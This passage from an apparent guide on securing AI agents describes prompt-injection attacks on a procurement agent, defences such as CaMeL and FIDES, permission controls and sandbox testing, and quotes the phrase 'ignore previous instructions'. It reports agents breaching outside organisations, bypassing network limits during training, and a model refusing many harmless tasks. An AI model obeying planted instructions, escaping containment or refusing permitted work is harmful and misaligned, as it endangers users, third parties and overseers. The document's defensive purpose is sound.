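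Marking is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort, and David C lists it among the measures that make an attack harder. A team can test part of it for conformance by checking that the software marks every piece of outside content. The test should include an email that contains the closing tag, because an attacker who guesses the tag can make the text after it look trusted.

### Training the model to rank instructions

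A developer can also train the model to prioritise instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., OpenAI, 2024) ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above text that a tool returns. Training on examples where these sources conflict teaches the model to follow the higher-ranked one. The model should still use facts in a tool result, such as a delivery date, but ignore an instruction there to forward the inbox.

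Another method shows the model two answers to the same poisoned input and trains it to prefer the one that ignores the injection. Researchers used this method to train Meta SecAlign, the model that looked strong on AgentDojo until Nasr and colleagues tested it with adaptive attacks.

Recent models resist hidden instructions better, at least against fixed attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the tools. With no defence beyond the model's own training, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 and in none of 949 cases against GPT-5.5. The paper warns that the zero may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than real immunity. OpenAI's attacker still succeeds occasionally against the newer GPT-6 Astra.

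This training may also make models refuse harmless tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it recognised an environment built for prompt injection tests. That count can't come from the run without extra defences, because Fable 5 completed 69 per cent of the tasks in that run, so it is a poor estimate of refusals in normal use. A buyer should measure refusals on its own ordinary tasks.

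The procurement company can't train the model itself. It can only choose one that resists hidden instructions well and retest it after each update, because the protection comes from the supplier and may change even when the company's own software doesn't.

### Filters and format checks

A filter inspects text before the model reads it. Some filters classify each passage as safe or hostile, and the software drops the hostile ones. Others rewrite the text. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe DataFilter, a separate model that receives the user's request and the outside text and removes planted instructions while keeping what the task needs. The filter has to cover tool results as well as the user's messages, because indirect injection arrives through the tools.

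Debenedetti and colleagues tested a classifier of this type on AgentDojo in 2024. It cut the attack success rate to about 8 per cent, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed only around 40 per cent of its ordinary tasks. Newer filters may be better, but false alarms are hard to avoid because hostile messages are rare. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 outside documents a month, ten of them hostile, and the filter catches 90 per cent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The filter would catch nine attacks and block about 100 harmless documents. A company that loosens the filter to reduce false alarms will miss more attacks.

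More recently, more than half of attacks on Opus 4.6 in the graphical setting had still succeeded after 200 attempts, even with Anthropic's additional safeguards, which may include more than classifiers. David C is particularly wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. He also advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

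Format checks are more dependable where the input has a predictable format. The delivery tracker only needs to return a date and one of a few status codes, so the agent's software can reject everything else. A planted paragraph then never reaches the model, and a conformance test can confirm this. The agencies' advice on input validation is probably best read as a call for such checks, but they don't help with a supplier's email, which has to contain free text.

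### A second model that checks actions

The agencies' "secondary agent" works later in the loop. After the first model proposes a tool call, this second model compares the call with the user's request. If the user asked for a summary of a delivery report and the first model proposes a payment, the second model should flag the mismatch.

*The Task Shield* (Jia et al., 2025) presents a checker of this kind. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it lowered attack success to 2.07 per cent, and the agent completed about 70 per cent of its tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) classes it as a heuristic defence, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but offers no guarantees.

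A team has to decide what the checker may read. If it reads the poisoned email, the same text can mislead both models. If it reads only the request and the proposed call, it's harder to attack, but it can't check whether the bank details in a payment match the invoice. It also has little basis for rejecting a call when the request is vague, because a request like "Deal with my inbox" could justify almost any action.

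In a related defence, the model picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, and the software removes the rest. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 successful attacks against an agent with this tool filter and 152 against one without it. The filter can't prevent an attack that uses a tool the task requires, so an agent that has to send one email can still be tricked into sending another.

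### Can anyone remove the weakness?

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. David C argues that detection, training and marking all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

This is his cautiously worded judgement about current language models, not a proof. The results for GPT-5.5 and Astra show that training can make successful attacks much rarer than they were when he wrote in December 2025. They don't refute him, because even a low success rate gives a persistent attacker a chance.

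The usual reply is that a system can be secure even if its model isn't, provided the system limits what a fooled model can do. David C accepts this and cites the CaMeL research as one of the first major publications on the approach. He suggests that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

### CaMeL on one email task

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) presents CaMeL, which builds on Simon Willison's "dual LLM" idea of using separate models for planning and reading. A privileged model plans without ever seeing untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools.

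Costa and colleagues describe a task that shows the design well. A user asks her agent to summarise recent emails on Project X and send the summary to her manager. One email, from an outsider, tells the agent to send the top email in the mailbox to the attacker. With CaMeL, the privileged model would turn the request into a short program, simplified here:

```
manager = look_up_manager()
emails  = search_emails("Project X")
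summary = quarantined_model("Summarise progress", emails)
send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

The privileged model writes this program from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before anyone opens an email. An ordinary software interpreter then runs it line by line. When the emails arrive, the interpreter stores them in a variable and attaches labels. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes two of these labels, one recording where a value came from and the other recording who may read it.

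The quarantined model now reads the outsider's instruction and may well obey it, but it can only return text, so it can't send the top email to anyone. The program contains no line that sends it either. The interpreter labels the summary with the sources of all the emails used to produce it.

Before it runs the last line, the interpreter calls a policy, a small function that receives the proposed call, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call. The policy matters most when an attacker changes the data but not the plan. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to "the project lead named in the emails", the plan would take the address from the quarantined model, and the outsider could supply his own address. The dual LLM idea alone would not prevent this. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what CaMeL's policies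 block, since the label shows that the address came from an untrusted email.

Policies can also block legitimate requests. If the manager wasn't copied on one of the emails, a strict rule about who may read its contents would block the message the user asked for. Someone has to decide whether her request counts as permission, and CaMeL only enforces that decision.

Even with good policies, the protection has two other limits. The quarantined model may produce a false summary based on the outsider's false claims. And if the plan contains a branch, such as "if the project is late, also email finance", the outsider can trigger it by claiming that the project is late. The outsider can influence which of the planned steps run but can't add new ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the protected property control-flow integrity and the remaining weakness branch steering.

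### How CaMeL performed

CaMeL's reported utility differs between versions of the paper. The first version, from March 2025, reported that CaMeL solved 67 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee. The revised version reports 77 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Comparing the first version's 67 per cent with the revised version's 84 per cent would overstate the loss of utility by ten percentage points.

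The October 2026 tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues cover newer models and include 949 attack cases for each model and setup. Several agents work together in every case.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
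| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The average overstates CaMeL's measured benefit for new models, because GPT-5.5 had no failures to prevent and Fable 5 had few. For such models, the reason to use CaMeL is its design, which should also hold against attacks outside the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off all data policies, so the results measure only the separation of planning from reading.

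The few attacks that still worked passed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, a database of job applicants contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on the applicants, summarised it and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. Each agent ran CaMeL, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its message, and the notification agent treated that message as its user's request, so it planned an extra email to the attacker. An extended version, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass such data separately from instructions, and no attack in the benchmark succeeded against it.

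CaMeL reduces task completion less as models improve. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the average drop across the five models was 21.6 percentage points, but the drop for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. A 13-point drop is still large for a company that wants its purchases made on time.

Teams also have to state the exact format of each tool's output in its description, because the privileged model writes code for results it hasn't seen. The benchmarks' descriptions didn't include this, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it.

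Peters-Gill and colleagues report a finding by Garby, Gordon and Sands that the interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies, so a value may keep a trusted label even though untrusted data determined it. The argument for the design still holds, but the software may not provide all the protection the design is supposed to give.

### FIDES and its successor

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES on the same separation, but it plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES replaces it with a variable name. The planning model can pass that name to another tool without reading the text.

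FIDES tracks labels with information-flow control, an older technique for following data through a program. One label records integrity, and anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data becomes untrusted. Another records who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Two basic policies use these labels. Under the first, the software allows an action with consequences only if the model chose it without seeing untrusted text. Under the second, the software sends data only to people who are allowed to read every source the data came from. Organisations can apply either or both to a given tool.

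The main difference from CaMeL is that the FIDES planner may open a variable. After that, its context counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions. To avoid this, the planner can ask the quarantined model a narrow question. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in her last three emails, the planner asks whether there is one and reads only a yes or no, which is too short to carry an instruction. A second query then extracts the date and participants, and the planner passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. An attacker could still get a false meeting into the calendar, but couldn't turn the request into a payment.

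Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent, 21 times against FIDES without policy checks, and never with the checks on. Hiding the text therefore stopped most of these attacks, but the guarantee came from the policy checks.

AgentDojo's scorer recorded three successful attacks, but the researchers inspected them by hand and removed them, leaving zero. Across all the tests, they excluded cases where a policy had blocked the call, cases where the policy allowed the action, and attacks that altered some text without changing the agent's steps. These exclusions are reasonable for a test of the policies, but a company might care a great deal about altered text.

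The paper also gives several figures for utility, which are easy to confuse. The introduction gives a 6.3 per cent reduction in utility from hiding text with the policies off. The GPT-4o results show a gap of 23.7 percentage points between FIDES and the basic agent, also with the policies off. The claim that FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent applies when both have policies on. A buyer choosing between protection and no protection needs to compare the undefended basic agent, which completed about 82 per cent of tasks, with the fully protected FIDES, which completed about 52 per cent. Both figures are weighted by the number of tasks in each environment.

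The labels were also easier to assign than they would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked every field targeted by an AgentDojo attack as untrusted. A company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, and a single field wrongly marked as trusted would let planted text reach the planner.

Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons overstate how much defences hinder agents. Real agents often ask a person before each consequential action, but researchers usually compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that never has to ask. Kolluri's team therefore measured how many tasks an agent could finish without any approvals. With o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks alone, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 59.1 per cent for the team's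 own system, Prudentia.

Prudentia tells the planning model about the policies, so the model can avoid opening a variable too early. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document once. If an email lists ten jobs, for example, the user can approve the email instead of each job. This saves time, but the user has to notice if an attacker has added an eleventh job.

On WASP, the benchmark for agents that use a browser, no attacks succeeded against Prudentia, which needed no approvals. Against an ordinary agent, 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and website. But the legitimate tasks only involved posting a comment or voting for a post, which an agent can do without reading anything an attacker wrote.

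### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

Most teams won't build an interpreter, and simpler designs may be enough for a narrow job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The examples below are illustrative.

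| Pattern | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | A help desk agent that sends one of 20 standard links |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it reads outside data | Read today's calendar, then email it to a colleague |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Mark each of 300 invoices as paid or unpaid |
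| Dual LLM | A planning model handles untrusted text only through variables | Forward a summary without reading it |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, and software runs it | CaMeL |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text from the context once the model no longer needs it | Turn a customer's question into a database query, then delete the question before writing the answer |

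Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their design patterns to ten case studies but report no attack success rates, so a team has to test its own implementation. The patterns also differ in how much protection they give. With the plan-then-execute pattern, an attacker can't add a step to the agent's plan but may still change the text of an email the agent sends.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for instance with human approval.

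Meta's rule takes minutes to apply. Copilot had all three properties when EchoLeak worked, because it could read a stranger's email, search private files and send data out by displaying a link. The procurement agent also has all three, so the rule calls for supervision, much like the agencies' advice on human approval. No benchmark supports the rule, and an agent with only two properties can still be unsafe, since even without private data it could post whatever a stranger tells it to on the company's public website.

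| Approach | What it restricts | Test results | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted data can't add steps to a plan | Attack success of 0.2% across several agents, without data policies | 13 to 22 points of task completion on AssetOpsBench |
| FIDES | Policies block actions and data flows according to labels | No successful attacks on AgentDojo, by its designers' count | About 30 points of task completion with GPT-4o |
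| Design patterns | Depends on the pattern | Case studies only | The agent can do fewer kinds of task |
| Rule of Two | The combination of abilities in one session | None | Supervision, or a less capable agent |

The two percentages come from different models and benchmarks, so they don't show that CaMeL is cheaper than FIDES.

### Tasks these designs can't yet handle

The hardest tasks are those in which outside text is supposed to decide what the agent does. When a user says "do the jobs on this list", for example, the agent has to follow instructions in a document. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right steps depend on the data. By their percentages, about 20 of the 97 tasks are of this kind, including seven of the 16 banking tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and carry out what it says, and FIDES blocks most of these by design.

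One banking task succeeded by luck. The user asked the agent to change her password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a payment suspicious from its size alone, without reading the untrusted description, so the policy allowed the password change. Agents can't be relied on to guess correctly without reading the evidence.

CaMeL has trouble whenever a plan needs revising. If a file is missing, an ordinary agent can look elsewhere, but CaMeL can do so only if its plan already allowed for that. In some maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't get data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The plan continued with the wrong data because the planning model wasn't given any information about the substitution. Peters-Gill and colleagues also limit their guarantee to agents arranged in a hierarchy, so it doesn't cover agents that message each other freely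 or share memory.

These designs do not cover some other attacks. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so a dishonest buyer or a poisoned tool description could still misdirect the agent. The model could also make a harmful mistake without any attacker.

### What the agencies' wording leaves out

Prompt injection has more benchmarks than any other agent risk, but the agencies' recommendations don't closely match the strongest evidence. The agencies name filters and instruction hierarchies, which researchers have often tested and broken, but not information-flow control, which has the best results against planted instructions meant to change which actions the agent takes.

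The Australian Signals Directorate comes close to describing the dual LLM pattern when it tells developers to define explicit control flows and to separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". An engineer who already knew the pattern could build it from this advice, but one who didn't might draw a flow chart and paste it into the prompt, and the model could still deviate from it. The advice on roles is also easy to miss when looking for a defence against prompt injection, because it appears under third-party components.

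The omission is odd because the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped write the guidance, and David C, one of the centre's technical directors, had recommended this type of design five months earlier. The agencies may have thought the design too new for general advice, or its drawbacks too large. The losses in utility are a reason for some caution, but the guidance should still have included the option and explained the trade-off.

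For the procurement agent, a testable version of "explicit control flows" might be that no text from the delivery tracker can add a payment or change a payment's recipient or amount. The company could have the agent write its plan from the buyer's request, save that plan, and run it 200 times with a different hostile reply from the tracker each time. The payment calls should match those from a harmless reply with the same status code, and a single extra or altered payment would disprove the claim.

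If the plan releases the final payment when the tracker reports a delivery, an attacker who controls the tracker could still trigger the payment with a false status code. The company should make that payment depend on a record the tracker can't change, such as the warehouse's own receipt for the goods.

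## Limiting identity, permissions and the execution environment

If planted text makes the procurement agent request a payment, the damage depends on what the agent can reach and what its credentials allow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give their most specific advice on limiting both. They recommend a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, short-lived credentials, a new authorisation decision for every request, lists of approved tools, and isolation. An engineer could write a pass-or-fail test for most of these with little interpretation, but deciding what each agent should be allowed to do is much harder.

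### One payment, step by step

Suppose a buyer asks the agent to pay invoice 8841, for $3,200, from a supplier called Northgate, and the model writes a call to the payment tool. In a company that follows all of this advice, software then checks five things before the payment can go through.

| Question | What settles it | Answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is calling? | A certificate that belongs to the agent's software | The procurement agent |
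| On whose behalf? | A token from the company's login system | The buyer |
| What does the token cover? | Details inside the token | One payment of up to $3,200 for invoice 8841, within five minutes |
| Does company policy allow it now? | A policy decision point | Yes, because the buyer still has payment rights and the invoice matches an approved purchase request |
| Where does the call run? | An isolated container | In a container that can reach the payment tool's server and the model, and nothing else |

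The certificate could come from SPIFFE, which *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes as a framework for giving cryptographic identities to workloads, or running software. SPIRE is a program that implements it. A SPIRE component on the machine checks facts about the running software, such as which container it is in, against a list of registered workloads. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate that renews automatically, so nobody has to keep a password in a configuration file. The certificate identifies the software but does not record what the model has read, so a hijacked agent's certificate is still valid.

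The agent's software uses the certificate to connect to the payment tool's server by mutual TLS. Ordinary TLS, which protects most websites, proves the site's identity to the visitor, and mutual TLS also requires the caller to prove its identity. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends mutual TLS for every call between agents or from an agent to a service "to ensure non-repudiation", so that nobody can later deny having made a call. Mutual TLS alone doesn't achieve that, because it authenticates the connection without leaving a signed record of each message. The agencies also recommend signing commands, which would create such a record. Testing only the connection therefore wouldn't show whether a company could prove who ordered a payment.

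### Acting for a user

The certificate doesn't identify the person who asked for the payment. One of the agencies' scenarios shows why that matters. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". He isn't in the IT group allowed to delete those logs, but the agent can delete them because the system checks only the agent's permissions, not his.

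OAuth is a standard that lets a program act for a user without having the user's password. The buyer logs in to an authorisation server, which issues the agent a token, a signed piece of data that other systems can verify. With an extension called Token Exchange, the token can name both the buyer who delegated the task and the agent that is carrying it out. The company's policy can then require a call to pass three limits:

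allowed calls = buyer's rights ∩ agent's limits ∩ task's grant

The buyer may pay any invoice and amend contracts. The agent's limits let it pay invoices up to $5,000 but give it no access to contracts, and the grant for this task covers only invoice 8841. Paying that invoice is therefore the only call that all three sets of permissions allow. In the patching scenario, the insider doesn't have permission to delete logs, so the agent couldn't delete them for him.

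The same rule should apply to reading. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute that searches should return only records the user is permitted to see. The software filters out all other records before they enter the model's context, so no prompt can get the model to reveal them.

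NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, says that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. It warns that this destroys accountability, because no one can tell from the logs whether the agent or the person acted. The same problem arises when someone runs an agent on a laptop under their own user account. The agent can then do everything that person can do, using any credentials stored in local files.

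### What the token allows

Traditional OAuth tokens describe access in broad terms, such as permission to make payments. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a token also specify the supplier, the invoice and the maximum amount.

A token should also work at only one service. According to Booth and colleagues, MCP mainly uses OAuth to authorise agents and follows the draft OAuth 2.1 standard. MCP's security guidance forbids a server to accept a token issued for a different service. The payment tool's server therefore has to obtain a separate token for the finance system instead of forwarding its own. Without this rule, a compromised server could reuse every token it received. Permissions could still widen as a request passes through several agents, and the Transaction Tokens specification is meant to carry the original limits along the chain.

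Most tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone holding a copy can use. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent connected to its customers' Salesforce systems, and took data from more than 700 organisations. In *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, Kovalsky blames the tokens' broad, rarely reviewed access. He works for Netskope, which sells security products, but the case supports him on this point. The attackers didn't need to fool a model, so a perfect score on a prompt injection benchmark would not have protected those customers.

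NIST recommends DPoP, which ties a token to a private key. The caller uses that key to sign a proof for each request, so a stolen token is useless by itself. This fits the agencies' advice to require a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. DPoP doesn't help if the attacker controls the agent's machine and can use the key there.

Short expiry times help less with agents than with people. An agent that makes ten calls a second could use a five-minute token 3,000 times. The procurement company's token is safer because it both expires and covers only one payment.

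An unexpired token can be out of date. If the company suspends the buyer two minutes after issuing the token, the token's signature remains valid. The agencies therefore recommend checking every request at a central policy decision point. The software in front of the finance system holds the payment call and identifies the agent, the buyer, the action and the invoice to the decision point. The decision point looks up the buyer's current rights and returns "allow" or "deny". AuthZEN, another specification that NIST mentions, standardises this exchange so that products from different companies can work together.

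### NIST's identity project

A company can build most of this system with existing standards, but work to adapt them to agents is at an early stage. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues on 5 February 2026. The paper proposes a project to apply identity standards to agents inside companies and government agencies. The project would initially exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a customer's shopping agent.

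Much of the paper consists of questions to industry. Booth and colleagues ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether its identity should last longer than a task, and how to handle authority that a user delegates. They also ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. Three months later, the six agencies recommended least privilege without answering that question.

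The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, described a related gap in its response to a separate NIST request for information: users and agents expect fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing. Other industry bodies are also working on agent identity, including the Coalition for Secure AI, which published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) in March.

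The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update. NIST has since published several further documents:

- The August post warned against shared passwords, static credentials and broad access.
- On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.
- On 27 October it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).
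- By mid-November it had also released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

Under the tenets, each agent has an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. Biometric Update reports that stopping a confused deputy requires several tenets together, including delegation, least privilege and deterministic access decisions. The patching scenario is consistent with this, since a strong identity for the agent would have made no difference without a check on the user.

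The project will end with a practice guide that contains example systems and build details. Until it appears, there is no tested NIST design to copy, so a supplier that claims to follow NIST's agent identity work can only be following principles and general standards.

### Writing the policy

Rittenhouse and Johnson call default-deny for tool calls the most important design pattern in agent security. Under this rule, the software refuses every call unless a policy expressly allows it. They name two open-source policy engines that can apply it at scale, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. AWS, Rittenhouse's employer, created Cedar, but the principle doesn't depend on either engine.

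A Cedar policy for the procurement agent might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"procurement",
  action == Action::"pay_invoice",
  resource
) when {
  context.buyer_has_payment_rights &&
  context.amount <= resource.approved_amount &&
  context.recipient == resource.supplier_account
};

forbid (
  principal == Agent::"procurement",
  action == Action::"change_bank_details",
  resource
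);
```

The first rule allows a payment if the buyer has payment rights, the amount is within the approved limit and the money goes to the supplier's recorded account. The second prevents the agent from changing bank details, even if someone later adds a rule that would allow it, because in Cedar a matching "forbid" overrides any "permit". If a developer connects a new tool, Cedar refuses every call to it until someone writes a rule permitting it. With a deny list, the new tool would work immediately, and the team would have to notice the danger before they could block it.

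The company also has to stop the agent from editing the supplier's recorded account number, just as it has to protect the purchase request.

Progent, a 2025 research system, has a policy language designed for agents. A policy names a tool, sets conditions on its inputs and specifies what happens when a call breaks them, such as returning an error message so that the model tries another approach. A language model can draft the policies from the user's request and update them during the task. The Progent paper reports large reductions in attack success on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, while the agents remained useful.

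Those results depend on the policies as well as the engine. Automatic policy updates carry a risk because a model that has just read an attacker's text might widen the policy to allow what the attacker wants.

Even a crude restriction can help a lot, as the tool filter did in the comparison by Costa and colleagues. When a task needs a dangerous tool, a policy on the tool's inputs can sometimes stop the attacks that such a filter lets through.

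### From an open-ended request to a narrow grant

The invoice was an easy case because the request named one action. Suppose the buyer instead writes, "Get the Leeds office ready for four new starters on Monday." She hasn't named any goods, suppliers or amounts, so the agent has to read something to work them out. A company can handle this by granting access in stages.

People set the agent's outer limits before any request arrives. It may read the equipment catalogue and order from the company's 300 approved suppliers, but it may never edit a supplier's details. When the buyer's request arrives, the software grants the agent read access to the catalogue, the Leeds stock list, and the new starters' job titles and start dates, but not their personnel files. The agencies give a similar example of excessive access, in which a calendar bot can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting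 user's.

The agent finds that Leeds has enough desks and chairs but no laptops or headsets. It proposes buying four laptops at $1,150 each and four headsets at $60 each, for a total of $4,840. The company has to decide how broad the permission to place orders should be.

| Grant | What it allows | What a hijacked agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's ordering rights | Any order from any approved supplier | Order anything, up to the buyer's own limit |
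| A category and a budget | Office equipment from any approved supplier, up to $6,000, until Monday | Spend $6,000 on the wrong equipment or send it to a thief |
| The exact plan | The listed items from two named suppliers, delivered to Leeds | Place the planned order and nothing else |

The exact plan is the safest, but it fails if the laptop supplier runs out of stock. The agent then has to request a new grant, which may delay the laptops. The category grant would let it switch suppliers without a new request.

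A sensible compromise is to be strict about the fields that determine who receives the goods or money, and looser about the rest. The company could let the agent choose any of three laptop suppliers and pay up to 10 per cent more, but fix the delivery address. A hijacked agent might then buy from an expensive supplier, but it couldn't steal the laptops. These limits also keep the maximum loss at $5,324, which the company can calculate without knowing how well the model resists attacks.

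The model can draft the grant, but other software must check it against the outer limits before issuing it. The agencies say agents should never be able to modify their own privileges. The buyer should also confirm the plan, because a sentence planted in a catalogue entry could have changed it. Confirming one plan is less tiresome for her than confirming every call.

These grants expire, but the outer limits tend to grow. Kovalsky calls this "authority drift". A developer connects a new tool to solve an urgent problem, or chooses broad access because it's quicker to set up, and nobody reviews the agent's permissions as a whole. A reviewer who checked each quarter which permissions the agent had used would find many of the unnecessary ones. Some rarely used permissions are still needed, such as the right to cancel a faulty order, so someone has to judge each case.

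### Why conformance tests suit these controls

A tester can check these controls without getting a model to misbehave, by taking a valid payment call, changing one fact and confirming that the system refuses the altered call. The original call also has to succeed, because a system that refused everything would pass every test that uses an altered call.

| Change to the valid call | Recommendation tested |
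|---|---|
| Remove the agent from the trusted registry | Deny access to unregistered agents |
| Send the token again after six minutes | Use credentials that expire |
| Send a copy of the token without the agent's key | Require a fresh proof before each privileged call |
| Name a user who has no payment rights | Check the caller against user or agent groups |
| Suspend the buyer between two calls | Verify authorisation for each request |
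| Call a tool version that nobody has approved | Restrict agents to approved tools and versions |
| Try to change the agent's own permissions | Prohibit agents from modifying their privileges |

The fifth test is especially useful because it catches an agent that keeps relying on old authorisation decisions, which is the fault in one of the agencies' scenarios. Ordinary tests often miss this fault because each call is valid when the test begins.

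Attack benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing permission checks directly. None of the attacker's goals in AgentDojo involves an expired token or a suspended user. If the model resists all 629 attacks, no malicious call reaches the permission check, so the score would be the same even if the check were broken. Benchmarks are better for comparing policies, because they can show whether a narrow grant blocks ordinary tasks.

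However, conformance tests do not detect when an agent misuses access it properly holds. If Northgate sends an invoice for monitors it never delivered, and the invoice matches an approved purchase request, every check in the table will pass and the company will pay. Kim and colleagues call this type of attack malicious data injection and treat it separately from planted instructions. The attacker supplies false data, such as a value in a financial transaction, and the agent acts on it without receiving any instruction.

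Permitted reads can cause harm too. A buyer may be allowed to see each supplier's prices separately, but not a table comparing all their confidential discounts. Booth and colleagues ask how to decide whether a user may see information an agent has combined from several sources. Testing each read call separately isn't enough to decide this, because every call is allowed.

The tests also cover only the credentials the company knows about. NIST warns that agents pursuing a goal may find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access. For example, the procurement agent's own token could pass every test, but an old administrator key left in a shared folder could still give the agent full control of the finance system. The tests should therefore include a search for exposed keys in everything the agent can read.

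### Sandboxes and network limits

Isolation limits what the agent can do with such a key. The agencies recommend separating high-risk agents from other systems and denying those agents write access to logs. The details of isolation depend on the kind of agent. Kim and colleagues identify unauthorised code execution and tampering with files as the main risks for coding agents. Agents that operate a whole computer have much wider access, while web agents are most exposed to planted text and data theft.

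In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Gartner analyst Meghan Hollis says that ordinary network segmentation and firewall rules can isolate an agent from production systems and the internet. She also advises checking for open ports and backdoors. Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix lets his agents communicate only on "very specific ports to a very specific target". For agents on laptops, NIST suggests a tightly controlled container where the agent can run code and commands.

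Several disclosures in 2026 show why checking these limits matters as much as designing them. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents had probably carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

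These cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many sandboxes held. They also involved some of the most capable models, and in the first two cases the models were taking cyber security tests. A procurement agent that can't run code has far fewer ways to escape. But both developers know these models well and had strong reasons to contain them. If their restrictions failed, a smaller company has little reason to trust a design document that says its agent has no internet access.

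A failed sandbox can also harm people who never chose to use the agent. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's guidance leaves these victims exposed. Tests should therefore cover what the agent can reach both inside and outside the company running it.

The procurement company could state its requirement as a testable claim that software in the agent's container can connect only to the payment tool's server and the model provider. An engineer then runs a simple program inside the container that tries to alter the logs and reach a long list of other addresses, including public websites, neighbouring agents and the company's finance database. The engineer should record the connections from outside the container, where software running inside can't change the record. The engineer should repeat the test after every change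 to the container or the network, since one temporary firewall rule can undo the isolation.

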